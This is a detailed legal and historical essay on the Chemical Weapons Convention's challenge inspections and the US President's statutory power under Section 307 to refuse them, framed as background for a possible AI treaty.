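# The US President's Right to Refuse Chemical Weapons Inspections, and What It Implies for an AI Treaty

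## How challenge inspections work and why the treaty allows no refusal

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans chemical weapons and requires each member state to admit international inspectors to any site where another member suspects a violation. It gives no state the right to refuse these inspections. However, a 1998 US law lets the President refuse an inspection that "may pose a threat" to national security. This conflict is relevant to artificial intelligence because a future AI treaty might send inspectors to companies that also work for armed forces.

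Negotiators in Geneva finished the convention on 3 September 1992, after about twenty-five years of talks, and governments began signing it in Paris on 13 January 1993 (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *U.S. Capability to Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1994). The United States and 129 other countries signed in the first month. The treaty took effect on 29 April 1997. Members may not develop, make, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and they must destroy any they have. The treaty created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague to verify compliance. Its staff, the Technical Secretariat, carries out the inspections, and an Executive Council of 41 member states oversees the work.

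### Routine and challenge inspections

Most OPCW inspections are routine visits to facilities that the state itself has declared. Jonathan Tucker's *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban* explains how the negotiators decided what states must declare. Many poisons and many of their ingredients have ordinary commercial uses, so the treaty sorts the known ones into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 holds warfare agents such as sarin and mustard, which have no significant commercial use. Schedule 2 holds chemicals that industry uses in small amounts, and Schedule 3 holds those it uses in bulk. States must declare any plant that makes listed chemicals above a set quantity, and scrutiny is heaviest for Schedule 1. They must also declare plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, and the Secretariat inspects a small fraction of these each year.

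The ban is much wider than the schedules. It covers any toxic chemical made or kept for use as a weapon, including compounds invented after the treaty took effect. A government could therefore produce an unlisted agent at an undeclared plant, and routine inspectors would have no reason to go there. Tucker quotes a 2003 warning from the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board that the inspection system could not detect a violation involving unlisted chemicals, "perhaps with the exception of challenge inspection".

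A member state that suspects another of violating the treaty can request a challenge inspection of any place, declared or not. No member has yet requested one. These inspections were meant to deter cheating by making any building a state controls open to a visit, and that deterrent depends on the state being unable to refuse.

### From request to report

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* sets out the rights and duties for challenge inspections, and *Part X. Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, in the treaty's Verification Annex, gives the detailed procedure.

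The state that wants an inspection sends its request to the Executive Council and, at the same time, to the Director-General, who heads the Secretariat. The request must specify the state to be inspected, the point of entry (usually an airport), the size and type of the site, and the treaty provisions that state may have broken. It must also include "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion. *CWC Article by Article*, the US government's commentary on the treaty (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site), interprets this phrase as not requiring the requesting state to hand over sensitive intelligence. The requesting state can also withhold the exact location of the site until the Director-General needs it to notify the inspected state.

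Under Article IX, members should first try to settle their doubts by consultation "whenever possible", but this is "without prejudice to the right" to request an inspection. In 2001 Tucker reported in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* that China, Cuba, India, Iran, Pakistan and Russia were arguing that a state must exhaust all consultations before it can request a challenge inspection. The treaty's wording contradicts this argument, and Tucker and the US commentary both reject it.

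Once a state requests a challenge inspection, it goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes within 12 hours to stop it. The Council can do this only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Stopping an inspection takes three quarters of all members, or 31 votes on a Council of 41. Neither the accusing nor the accused state may take part in the decision. If both sit on the Council, 39 votes remain, and the inspection goes ahead if at least nine members abstain or vote no. The Secretariat continues preparing for the inspection while the Council decides.

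*The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes a workshop scenario that shows how little time the Council has to act. The fictional request reaches the Director-General at 7:45 on a Monday morning. The Council convenes at 1:00 p.m., hears briefings from the Secretariat, and has until 7:45 p.m. to find a majority to stop the inspection. It fails to do so, and the inspection team continues packing.

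The treaty also sets a limit for nearly every later step. In the table, "arrival" means the team's arrival at the point of entry.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Director-General acknowledges the request | 1 hour after receiving it |
| Executive Council may stop the inspection | 12 hours after receiving the request |
| Director-General notifies the inspected state, naming the site | At least 12 hours before planned arrival |
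| Inspected state begins to record vehicles leaving the site | 12 hours after arrival |
| Inspected state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another | 24 hours after arrival |
| Team reaches the perimeter | 36 hours after arrival (24 for a declared facility) |
| Talks on a disputed perimeter end | 72 hours after the team reaches the site |
| Inspected state gives access inside the requested perimeter | 108 hours after arrival |
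| Length of the inspection | 84 hours, unless the inspected state agrees to more |
| Team submits its preliminary report | 72 hours after returning to base |
| Inspected state receives the draft final report | 20 days after the inspection |
| Team submits its final report | 30 days after the inspection |

The longest delay comes from arguments over the perimeter, the line around the area under inspection. The requesting state draws it first, at least ten metres outside any building and without cutting through existing security fences. The inspected state may propose a different line, but for an undeclared site Part X requires that line to enclose the whole original area. The inspected state can therefore enlarge the area but cannot exclude a sensitive building from it. If the two sides still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the inspected state's line becomes final. This hardly hinders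 the inspectors, because the state must still give them access within the area originally requested. The limit of 108 hours is the 36 hours allowed for transport plus the 72 for talks.

With the shortest lawful notice, inspectors may therefore wait five days after the warning before they are let in. Declared facilities get less time, and at most of them the team goes in after a briefing of no more than three hours.

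Five days is long enough to remove evidence, so the treaty requires monitoring of the site's exits. The inspected state must start logging departing traffic, with written records, photographs or video, no later than 12 hours after the team lands. The inspectors take over when they reach the perimeter. They may photograph and search departing vehicles, though not people or private cars, and may take air, soil and effluent samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the line. Counting the notice period, about a full day can still pass before anyone has to record what drives out, and for up to another day the records may come from the accused government alone. That could be enough time to remove a few drums, but a production line, or the contamination it leaves in the soil, would be much harder to remove.

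Once inside, the team follows a plan that it has shown to its hosts. It must start with the least intrusive methods it thinks adequate, and it may not seek or record information clearly unrelated to the suspected violation. The 84 hours are consecutive and include nights, as Tucker points out. Citizens of the accusing and inspected states cannot serve on the team, but the accusing state may send an observer if the inspected state agrees.

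The final report contains the inspection team's findings and its assessment of how much access and cooperation it received. Before the report circulates, the inspected state can ask the Secretariat to remove confidential material unrelated to chemical weapons. The report then goes to every member, and the Executive Council considers whether anyone broke the treaty and whether the requesting state abused its right to ask for an inspection. If the Council finds abuse, it must examine whether that state should pay towards the cost of the inspection.

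The Council can "address" concerns about violations, but it does not rule on them as a court would. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, this was a compromise between some developing countries, which wanted an international body to rule on violations, and the United States and others, which wanted each state to decide for itself. The Council can ask a state to put matters right within a set time. If the state does not, the Council can recommend that the full membership suspend some of that state's rights, and in grave and urgent cases it must take the matter to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. A state that kept inspectors out would face these measures, but nobody would force their way in, so the rule against refusal rests on legal obligation and political consequences.

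### What the inspected state may protect

The central duty is in paragraph 10 of Article IX, which says each member "shall permit the Technical Secretariat to conduct the on-site challenge inspection". The official US commentary calls this obligation "unconditional" and says a state has "no right of refusal", unlike under the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery and aircraft. This reading carries weight because the US has a statute that provides for refusal, so no government had more reason to look for a right of refusal in the Article IX text.

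The next paragraph of Article IX requires the inspected state to make every reasonable effort to show that it complies, and to give access within the requested site to establish the relevant facts. The state may still protect sensitive installations and confidential information that have no connection with the treaty. To combine access with this protection, the state and the inspectors negotiate how far the team can go in each place and what it can do there, a process called managed access.

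Part X lists ways the inspected state can protect sensitive information. Staff may remove secret papers from offices, cover equipment with shrouds, log off computers and switch off displays. The state may insist that chemical analysis of samples report only whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present, so that the results reveal nothing else about the plant. At a site with many similar buildings, the two sides may agree that the inspectors will pick a certain number at random. In exceptional cases, a single inspector may enter a room while the rest of the team waits outside.

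A state that covers an object or closes a room must then make every reasonable effort to show that the object or room has nothing to do with the suspected violation, for example by lifting part of a shroud or letting an inspector look in from the doorway. If it gives less than full access to any place, activity or information, it must try to supply other evidence that answers the concern. According to the US commentary, a state may deny access to parts of a site, but it must then consult the inspectors and try to agree with them on the best alternative proof.

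A lawyer arguing for a right of refusal would probably start with paragraph 41 of Part X, but the surrounding text makes that argument hard to sustain. The paragraph gives the inspected state a right, under managed access, to do what is "necessary to protect national security". Read generously, this could include denying all access if nothing less would protect a secret. But managed access is a way of giving access, and the same paragraph requires the greatest degree of access and forbids a state to use the exceptions to hide a breach of the treaty. Paragraph 39 requires access within 108 hours and has no exception for security. Most importantly, Part X belongs to an annex that sets out how states carry out Article IX, and a clause about method is a weak basis for cancelling the duty in that article.

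Paragraph 41 also says that a state must give the greatest degree of access, taking into account its constitutional duties concerning property and "searches and seizures". This matters in the United States, where the Fourth Amendment restricts searches of private property and officials may need a warrant before they can take inspectors into a company's plant. The clause can slow or narrow an inspection, and a court could conceivably keep the team out of a particular building altogether. The government would then still have to provide alternative evidence. The clause covers only limits that a constitution already imposes, not an official's judgment that a visit would be unwelcome.

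Article IX lets the inspected state refuse the observer whom the accusing state proposes. The inspected state shall "as a rule" accept the observer, but it may decline, and the final report then records the refusal. Two paragraphs earlier, the article covers the inspection itself and gives no such option, which is unlikely to be an oversight.

The treaty sets no minimum level of access, and the phrase "every reasonable effort" gives an uncooperative government leeway. It could shroud most of a hall, admit one inspector for ten minutes and offer a stack of delivery records as its alternative proof. Such a visit might reveal little more than a refusal would, but the government would still have to negotiate with the inspectors and answer the suspicion in some way. The team would also report to every member on how the government had treated it.

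British trials offer some evidence on whether managed access can protect real secrets. Britain ran practice challenge inspections at its own government sites, largely to learn how to protect national security information. John Walker of the British Foreign Office told the 2002 workshop whose proceedings Tucker edited that no building had proved too sensitive for some form of access, provided that staff prepared the site carefully. The trials involved no real accusation and no hostile government waiting for the report, but they took place at the kind of facility where one would expect the case for refusal to be strongest.

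### The proposal of 1984 and the retreat from it

The demand for inspections without a right of refusal came from the United States. In 1984 Vice-President George Bush presented a US draft treaty, CD/500, to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where states were negotiating the ban. Amy Smithson's 1999 essay *Still Rudderless* describes the draft's centrepiece as inspections at any time and any place with no right of refusal, and says the proposal "truly shocked" other governments. Until then states had monitored arms control agreements from a distance, with satellites and intelligence. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree even to routine inspections on each other's soil until the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, and those inspections began in 1988.

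By 1991 the United States itself had drawn back. On 15 July it proposed a new text on challenge inspections, co-sponsored by Britain, Japan and Australia. Ten days later a member of the British parliament asked whether the government still supported challenge inspections "anytime, anywhere, without right of refusal". According to Hansard (1991), the official record of parliament, the minister, Douglas Hogg, did not repeat the phrase but answered that "intrusive challenge inspections" would be an essential element of the treaty. He also said that no other Western government had made formal representations about the new text.

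American critics of the treaty described the change more bluntly. *The Chemical Weapons Treaty*, published in 1992 by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, said the Bush administration had admitted the year before that its earlier proposal was unrealistic. A later Heritage paper, *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, treats the retreat as one of two American concessions that put the negotiations "on the fast track". The other was Bush's promise in May 1991, when he was President, to give up chemical weapons even for retaliation. Heritage opposed ratification, so it had a strong reason to present the final text as a retreat. But the dates support its point about speed, since the conference finished within about fourteen months of the July proposal, after more than two decades of talks.

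Negotiators spent those months bargaining over how far the inspected state could protect itself. The chairman of the negotiating committee held consultations open to all delegations and issued their outcome on 11 October as a basis for further drafting, in the Conference on Disarmament's *Article 9, Procedure for challenge inspections* (1991). The conference appointed Adolf Ritter von Wagner of Germany as chairman in January 1992, and he issued another text that March. In June twelve states, including China, India, Iran, Pakistan, Egypt and Mexico, submitted a joint paper on Article IX, one of several listed in the Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1992). Von Wagner filled in the details that were still open himself and defended the package in the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992).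 He presented challenge inspections as a way to reconcile three conflicting aims: the greatest possible assurance against cheating, respect for the inspected state's sovereign rights, and the prevention of abuse.

The Executive Council's vote was a compromise. Some developing countries feared that powerful states would use inspections to harass them, and they wanted the Council to decide whether each inspection should take place. The United States and others wanted every valid request to lead to an inspection automatically. According to the US commentary, the negotiators gave the Council a vote but made it hard to block an inspection by requiring a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. The developing countries' worries also led the drafters to state expressly that an accused government has a right, as well as a duty, to demonstrate its compliance.

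The final text keeps "any place" and "no refusal" from the 1984 formula. It gives up most of "any time", since a government can hold inspectors at the perimeter for days, and inspectors can no longer expect to see everything once inside. Some observers thought this conceded too much. *Wilton Park Arms Control Seminars, III* (1992), a set of notes from a meeting at a British conference centre that September, mentions "the weakened challenge provisions" and suggests that the rules for checking declared weapons and factories may be excessive by comparison. Governments with secrets received delay and managed access in exchange for giving up a right to refuse, so a state that takes these protections and also claims a right to refuse is keeping what it received without giving up what it agreed to.

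### No reservations to the articles

A state that dislikes part of a treaty can often join with a reservation, a formal statement that excludes or changes the effect of certain terms for that state alone. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XXII Reservations* prohibits any reservations to the treaty's articles, but permits reservations to the annexes if they are compatible with the treaty's "object and purpose".

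The duty to permit a challenge inspection is in Article IX, so no member can make a reservation to it. Part X is in an annex, and a state could in principle make a reservation to some detail there, perhaps about equipment or the handling of samples. A reservation to Part X that let the state keep inspectors out would still leave paragraph 10 of Article IX in force, and it would be very hard to reconcile with the purpose of a treaty that relies on inspection to show that its ban is working. Unless it persuaded the other members to amend the convention, a government that wanted a power to refuse could only write it into its own law.

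## The Senate's conditions and how the refusal power became law

The United States wrote a power to refuse inspections into domestic law in October 1998, eighteen months after it joined the convention. The power is in Section 307 of the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, not among the 28 conditions the Senate attached when it approved ratification on 24 April 1997.

The conditions and the statute both limit what inspectors can do in the United States and ban sending chemical samples abroad, but their legal standing differs. The conditions bind the President and are part of the terms on which the Senate agreed to join. Section 307 is an ordinary law that Congress could repeal, and it allows a President to refuse inspections but does not require it.

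### The vote on ratification

The Senate received the treaty in November 1993, and its committees held 13 hearings on it over three Congresses, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2003 report *Chemical Weapons Convention*. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee recommended approval with 7 conditions and 11 declarations in *Senate Executive Report 104-33*. Supporters postponed a vote planned for September 1996 because they were not sure of winning. A treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present, so 34 opponents in a full Senate could have defeated it.

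President Clinton made ratification a priority in 1997, and the White House negotiated with the main senators on both sides. The resolution that reached the floor on 23 April had 33 conditions. The negotiators had agreed on 28, which nobody could amend under the rules for the debate. The Senate voted separately on the other five and struck them all out. It then approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed. Clinton's *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) described the result as a joint product of the Senate and his administration, "of unusual breadth and scope".

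One of the five rejected conditions would have barred inspectors from certain countries. A month later, the implementing bill included a milder version that left the President to judge each inspector individually. The treaty already lets a state object to individual inspectors, and Section 303 of the bill required the President, when using that right, to give "great weight" to a reasonable belief that an inspector had links to terrorism, had committed a serious crime, or would pose a risk to the country's security or economic well-being. No court could review his objection.

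### The conditions that affect inspections

The full text of the Senate's 28 conditions is in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *U.S. Senate's Conditions to Ratification of the CWC* (1997). Many deal with money, export controls, intelligence or military defenses against chemical attack. Five directly concern inspections or the right to limit them.

Article XXII of the treaty bans reservations to its articles. Condition 1 required the President to tell every other member that the Senate "reserves the right" to approve the treaty with reservations anyway. Condition 17 explains why. The senators thought presidents had begun to negotiate treaties whose terms stopped the Senate from attaching reservations, and that this interfered with its constitutional role. They wanted American negotiators to stop agreeing to such terms. Condition 1 itself makes no reservation, and the resolution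 contains none to Article IX, although the senators believed they were free to make one.

Condition 12 declares that nothing in the treaty requires or authorizes any action that the US Constitution prohibits, "as interpreted by the United States", which leaves the interpretation to the United States rather than the OPCW. The condition could matter in a dispute over a search of private property. It does not give the President a general power to refuse inspections, since the Constitution does not prohibit an inspection merely because a President thinks it unwise.

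Condition 28 applies the constitutional limit on searches. If the owner of a site withholds consent, the government must obtain a search warrant before inspectors enter. A challenge inspection requires a criminal warrant based on probable cause, while a routine inspection requires only an administrative warrant. Of the conditions, this comes closest to a power of refusal, because a judge who found too little evidence could keep inspectors off private land. But the outcome would depend on the owner's objection and the judge's view of the evidence, not on the President's opinion about national security.

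Under Condition 13, if the President determines from persuasive information that another member is violating the treaty in a way that threatens US security, he must urgently seek a challenge inspection there. He must also report to the Senate, seek high-level talks with the country and apply any sanctions that US law requires. If the violation lasts more than a year, he must ask the Senate for a resolution supporting continued US membership. These duties apply only after the President makes that determination, so a President who prefers to avoid a confrontation can decline to make it.

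Other parts of the resolution also treat challenge inspections as useful to the United States. Condition 10 requires an annual report to Congress on any steps the government has taken to start one. Condition 22 limits the yearly US payment to the OPCW to $25 million, adjusted for inflation, but lets the President ask Congress for more if the organization could not otherwise carry out challenge inspections. The Senate also planned for inspections at home. Under Condition 21, a Defense Department agency should be able to help American sites prepare to receive inspectors.

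### The ban on sending samples abroad

Condition 18 required the President to certify that no sample collected in the United States under the treaty would go to a laboratory outside the country. This restricts a normal part of inspections. Inspectors can test samples on site, but the treaty also provides for more detailed analysis at laboratories that the OPCW's Director-General has certified.

Section 304(f) of the implementing act made the President's promise a standing legal ban. The same section lets the government require a site to provide samples, but the owner or operator decides whether its own staff, the inspectors or someone else present will take them.

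Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico linked the ban to the fear that companies would lose secrets about their chemicals. He hoped better instruments would remove the problem and mentioned a Los Alamos laboratory technique that used sound to tell whether a closed container held a known chemical agent. The Congressional Research Service gives national security as a second purpose of the ban. It also reports the main objection, that confining analysis to the United States would weaken other countries' confidence in the result.

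That objection seems strong for a challenge inspection of the United States, because the accusing government would have to rely on a laboratory on US territory. The secrecy concern is also real, but managed access already lets the inspected state limit what the analysis reports. The ban adds protection against a laboratory that ignored this limit and studied the sample for other purposes.

### The Judiciary Committee's rewrite

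The treaty took effect five days after the Senate's vote, and it requires each member to pass laws that apply its rules to people and companies. The Clinton administration's bill to do this was S. 610. The Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on it on 13 May 1997, replaced the entire text, and sent the new version to the full Senate, which passed it by voice vote on 23 May. The Congressional Record's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1997* (1997) contains the speeches about the bill and its rewritten text, including Section 307, "National security exception".

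Orrin Hatch, the Utah Republican who chaired the committee, said that the new text came out of negotiations with the administration and with Democrats. He said it differed "in several respects" from the original and explained three features: compensation for companies that lost property through an inspection, search warrants, and protection for confidential business information. He did not mention the refusal power. Nor did Patrick Leahy, the committee's senior Democrat, who discussed public access to government records, penalties for people who refused consent, and compensation.

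Joseph Biden, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, was the only senator who did. He objected to the power but supported the bill. He said he hoped to work with the administration on his concerns before the bill became law. He called the provision "section 401", apparently by mistake, since Section 401 of the printed bill covers reports by companies.

No senator said who had proposed the refusal power or why the country needed it, or referred to a written committee report that explained it. Domenici came closest to giving a reason when he welcomed protection for companies and federal installations against "frivolous challenge inspections", but he credited this protection to the requirement of probable cause for a warrant. The Congressional Research Service later described the refusal power and the sample ban together as measures to protect national security and commercial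 information. That is a plausible reading of Section 307, but it came five years after the law and not from its drafters.

The evidence about who wanted the provision is only circumstantial, and it does not identify an author. Hatch thanked four senators for their work on the bill: Biden, Leahy, Richard Lugar of Indiana and Jon Kyl of Arizona. Kyl and Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, had led the fight against the treaty. According to the Congressional Record, a supporter of the bill said in a House debate that November that it had strong backing "from the administration to Senators such as" Kyl and Helms. Opponents of a treaty would not usually support the law that implements it unless they had obtained terms they valued, and a right to refuse inspections could well have been one of them.

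The senators who passed Section 307 left no justification for it, so anyone who defends it has to work one out.

### The sanctions bill, the veto and the spending act

Biden and other critics expected another chance to change the text, perhaps when the House and Senate reconciled their versions, but they did not get the changes they wanted. In November 1997 the House took up the implementing legislation as Title II of H.R. 2709, a bill to punish foreign companies and individuals that helped Iran build ballistic missiles.

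The move renumbered the refusal power from Section 307 to Section 237, as Title III of S. 610, on inspections, became Subtitle C of Title II. The two sections are the same provision. The Congressional Research Service still used the House number, 237, in 2003, as do some other accounts. The sample ban in Section 304(f) also has a House number.

The Senate passed H.R. 2709 on 22 May 1998 by 90 votes to 4. Leklem (1998), in *CWC Implementing Legislation Passed by Senate; Future Uncertain*, reported that the United States had by then been in "technical non-compliance" with the treaty for more than a year because it could not declare its commercial chemical plants without the law. Senators from both parties had objected to the refusal power and the sample ban, but according to Leklem, their objections had no effect because support for sanctions was so strong. The House accepted the Senate's version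 on 9 June by 392 votes to 22 (Voteview, *105th Congress > House > Vote 839*).

Clinton vetoed the bill on 23 June because he thought its Iran sanctions were unnecessary and likely to damage cooperation with Russia. In his veto message, Clinton (1998) also called it "disappointing" that Congress had attached the chemical weapons legislation to the bill. The veto is therefore poor evidence that he opposed the refusal power.

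That October the House put the language of S. 610 into the Omnibus Appropriations Act, which funded much of the government for the coming year. The Congressional Research Service says the House did not amend the language. Both houses passed the act and Clinton signed it. The Congressional Research Service dates the signature to 20 October 1998, but the federal rules in vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* give 21 October as the date of enactment. The legislation is Division I of Public Law 105-277, and the refusal power is again Section 307.

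Congress had voted on the refusal power as part of a complete implementing bill, then a sanctions bill, and finally a spending act. The large majorities of 1998 show how popular sanctions on Iran were, but they are weak evidence of how many members wanted a President to be able to turn inspectors away. Clinton's signature is also weak evidence of support, since he could not reject Section 307 without rejecting the whole spending act.

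### Was the refusal power the price of ratification?

Tucker wrote in 2001 that the Clinton administration had accepted the implementing legislation "as part of a deal with Senate leaders" to secure ratification. If this is right, the refusal power helped bring the United States into the treaty, and critics would have to weigh the damage it does against the risk that the Senate would have voted no without it.

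The administration certainly took part in writing the legislation. Hatch had mentioned negotiations, and Leahy thanked officials from the National Security Council, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the Departments of Commerce, Defense and Justice in his speech, saying that some of them had worked with the committee late into the night. These officials are very unlikely to have overlooked Section 307.

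It is less clear that the administration gave way on Section 307 to win the ratification vote. The Senate had already voted, and the United States had already ratified, when the Judiciary Committee held its hearing and rewrote S. 610. Senate leaders might have obtained a promise in April about a provision that appeared in May, but Tucker gives no source for such a promise. Biden's behavior is also evidence against one. He had spent months negotiating the ratification resolution and would probably have known if the refusal power had been part of the bargain, yet within a month he was publicly opposing that power and hoping the administration would help change it.

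Tucker's account fits the sample ban much better. He lists the ban among the legislation's exemptions, and both it and the warrant rule were among the 28 conditions that the White House had accepted before the vote. The administration more likely accepted Section 307's refusal power because it needed an implementing law quickly. The Senate had already consented to the treaty, but the government could not carry out its new obligations until Congress passed that law.

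### What the United States told the other members

The United States ratified the convention on 25 April 1997, the day after the Senate's vote. In *Message to the Congress on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Clinton (1997) certified the same day that his government had told all other member states about the Senate's claimed right to make reservations, as Condition 1 required.

Governments send their formal statements about the convention to the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the official record of its membership. The United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons* lists these statements. The US entry is a single sentence that makes ratification subject to the condition that no sample collected in the United States will go to a foreign laboratory for analysis. It does not mention a power to refuse inspections.

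The sentence describes the sample rule as a condition relating to the treaty's annex on verification. Only the treaty's annexes are open to reservations, so this wording gave the United States at least an arguable legal basis for the rule, which it announced openly when it joined. The Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank, *Verdrag tot verbod van de ontwikkeling, de produktie, de aanleg van voorraden*) lists no objection from any other member. That does not prove that the other members approved, but they knew about the rule and could have protested.

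The American statement of April 1997 could hardly have included the refusal power, since the Judiciary Committee did not produce the text until May. The United States did not add it later either, although its diplomats evidently knew how to put a position on the record. The Dutch database shows that in June 2018 the American mission wrote to the United Nations about the same convention to deny that Palestine could join it.

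| US rule | Senate condition | Section of the 1998 act | In the US statement on ratifying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples must stay in the country | 18 | 304(f) | Yes |
| Inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses consent | 28 | 305 | No |
| The President may refuse an inspection | None | 307 | No |

The statement also omits the warrant rule, but the treaty itself requires inspected states to take account of their constitutional duties on searches. It has no similar provision for the refusal power. The Senate did not include that power among its terms for joining, and the United States did not present it to the other members as a limit on what it was accepting. Those members are entitled to expect the access that Article IX provides for, even though Section 307 allows a President to refuse an inspection under American law.

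## What the President may refuse and how a refusal would work

Section 307, codified at 22 U.S.C. § 6727, is a single sentence. It allows the President to deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States after determining that the inspection may threaten national security interests. Congress added no procedure, so the extent of the power depends on the wording of that sentence and the provisions around it.

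### The wording, phrase by phrase

The sentence opens with "Consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons". This phrase could be read as forbidding the President to refuse an inspection in order to hide a chemical weapon. It could also be read as only Congress's opinion that refusals on security grounds do not harm disarmament. The first reading is more natural, because under the second the phrase would have no legal effect. But the restriction is weak, since the President judges whether a refusal satisfies it.

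Section 307 refers to an objective rather than to the treaty's rules. In Section 304(d), Congress instead required inspectors to work promptly and at reasonable times, "consistent with the provisions of the Convention". If Section 307 had used those words, a President could hardly have invoked it to refuse a challenge inspection, because Article IX obliges every member to permit one.

The President can probably refuse both routine and challenge inspections. Section 307 covers a request to inspect "any facility" and does not mention the type of inspection. Congress could easily have limited it to one type, since Section 301 defines both and Section 305 has separate warrant rules for each. The best argument for a limit is the word "request". Under the treaty, a member state requests a challenge inspection, while the Technical Secretariat chooses the sites for routine inspections and notifies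 the government. But the act also uses the word for routine inspections. In the U.S. Code, the rules on warrants for routine inspections refer to "the requested inspection", and Section 302 preserves an owner's right to turn down "an inspection request" at plants with facility agreements, which set the terms for routine inspections.

"Any facility" also includes both private and government sites, so Section 307 covers an air base, a weapons laboratory and a commercial pesticide plant. Congress specified private facilities when it meant only those, as in Section 310, which offers Defense Department help to owners of facilities that the government neither owns nor operates. The power probably extends to some ships and overseas bases, because the definition printed with the U.S. Code's *National security exception* counts all places under American jurisdiction or control as part of the United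 States.

The President's right to refuse may not cover every place that can be inspected. Section 303 applies to any "plant, plant site, or other facility or location", but Section 307 refers only to a "facility". Someone could argue that an open field with buried shells is a location but not a facility. This would rarely matter, since a place with secrets to protect usually has buildings or equipment.

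A refusal depends on whether the President "determines" that the danger exists. No inspector, judge or other official has to agree. On its face, the text does not require the determination to be reasonable, although Congress did use the word "reasonable" in Section 303 for the President's belief that an inspector is dangerous.

The President may refuse an inspection that "may pose a threat", so even an unlikely or minor threat is enough. Almost any visit by foreign inspectors to a site with military secrets could meet this test. Congress set a stricter test in Section 103 of the act, which imposes sanctions on foreign governments that help inspectors leak American companies' secrets. The President may waive those sanctions only if the waiver is "necessary to protect" national security interests.

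The threat to national security must come from the inspection itself. A President who feared only an embarrassing finding could not honestly use Section 307, but most defense sites would contain a real secret that the President could cite instead.

Congress did not define "national security interests". The term easily covers weapon designs, military plans and intelligence methods, but less clearly covers trade secrets alone. Section 303 treats a risk to the country's "national security or economic well-being" as a reason to object to an inspector, whereas Section 307 omits economic well-being. A company that wanted only to protect a profitable process would normally have to rely on the act's warrant and confidentiality rules. A President could still refuse the inspection if disclosing the process would also weaken the country's defenses.

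### What Section 307 leaves out

The President does not have to explain a refusal to the OPCW, the accusing government, the owner or Congress. Section 307 sets no deadline for the decision and no expiry date for a refusal. Unlike the treaty, it does not require the government to offer anything in place of access, such as documents or a visit to part of the site.

It is also unclear whether a President could stop an inspection already under way. The words "deny a request" better fit a decision made before the inspectors enter than an order for them to leave.

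Congress does receive a yearly report on inspections under Section 309. *General Provisions*, the text of the act on the US government's website about the convention, sets out the eight things the report must contain:

- the companies that submit data under the act
- the number of inspections in the United States
- the number and identity of the inspectors, and how many the government barred
- the government's costs
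- the costs to business
- the circumstances of the inspections, including possible industrial espionage and misconduct
- claims of lost trade secrets and the government's response
- cases in which inspections outside the United States met disruption or delay

Congress required the report to include information about obstruction in other countries, but not about refusals by the US President. The report's count of inspections covers only those that took place, so it would leave out a refused inspection. The President could still report a refusal voluntarily, in the classified version if necessary, and any of the six committees that receive the report could ask about one.

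The act sets much stricter requirements for the sanctions waiver in Section 103. The President must send Congress a written certification with reasons, and the waiver takes effect only on the day Congress receives that certification. The drafters thus had a model for reporting a national security decision but did not apply it to inspections.

In the U.S. Code, Section 307 has no ban on court review of the President's refusals, while Section 303 bans court review of the President's objections to inspectors. A judge could infer from this difference that Congress meant to allow lawsuits over refusals.

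The law does not bar courts from reviewing a refusal, but this probably makes little practical difference. It is hard to see who would sue. The site's owner would seldom want the inspectors inside, and the accusing government would be more likely to complain in The Hague than to sue in Washington. If a case did reach a judge, the US government would argue that the law requires only a determination by the President, which leaves little for a court to examine.

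### Refusal by an owner

A private owner can also turn inspectors away, but a judge can override the refusal. Under Section 305, the government must first ask the owner, operator or person in charge for consent, which they may withhold "for any reason or no reason". If they refuse, the government may apply for a warrant. The judge hears the application without the owner unless the government asks otherwise.

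The judge must promptly issue an administrative warrant for a routine inspection if an affidavit shows, among other things, that the treaty is in force for the United States, that the site is subject to routine inspection, and that the Secretariat chose it by the proper procedure. The government does not have to show any wrongdoing.

To show probable cause for a challenge inspection, the government must give the judge the accusing state's evidence or reasons, the relevant information from the Secretariat, and any other evidence that someone has violated the act. A well-founded accusation could fail to meet this requirement, because the accusing state may withhold sensitive intelligence. Even if the judge grants a warrant, it may narrow the inspection, because it must list the areas, documents, computers and samples that the inspectors may examine or take.

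The government cannot make defense companies consent to inspections in advance. Section 308 prohibits agencies from requiring a contractor to give up a constitutional right for any purpose related to the treaty, and Section 102 extends the rule to anyone who receives a government benefit. An agency may still require access to check that a contractor is performing its contract. The Defense Department can therefore require a missile manufacturer to admit the department's own staff, but not to admit OPCW inspectors without a warrant.

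Section 306 makes it illegal for an owner to willfully refuse, delay or impede an authorized inspection, and the 1998 act set a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for each day of obstruction. If the President has refused the inspection, it is not authorized, so an owner who keeps inspectors out should face no penalty.

Under Section 303, every inspection of a public or private site also needs authorization from the US National Authority, the office that deals with the OPCW. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 13128* (1999) gives this role to the State Department. The requirement does not seem to give the department its own veto, because Section 303 ties authorization to the other rules on inspections and provides no independent ground for withholding it. If the President refused an inspection, the State Department could carry out the refusal simply by withholding its authorization and the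 written notice that Section 304 requires before any inspection.

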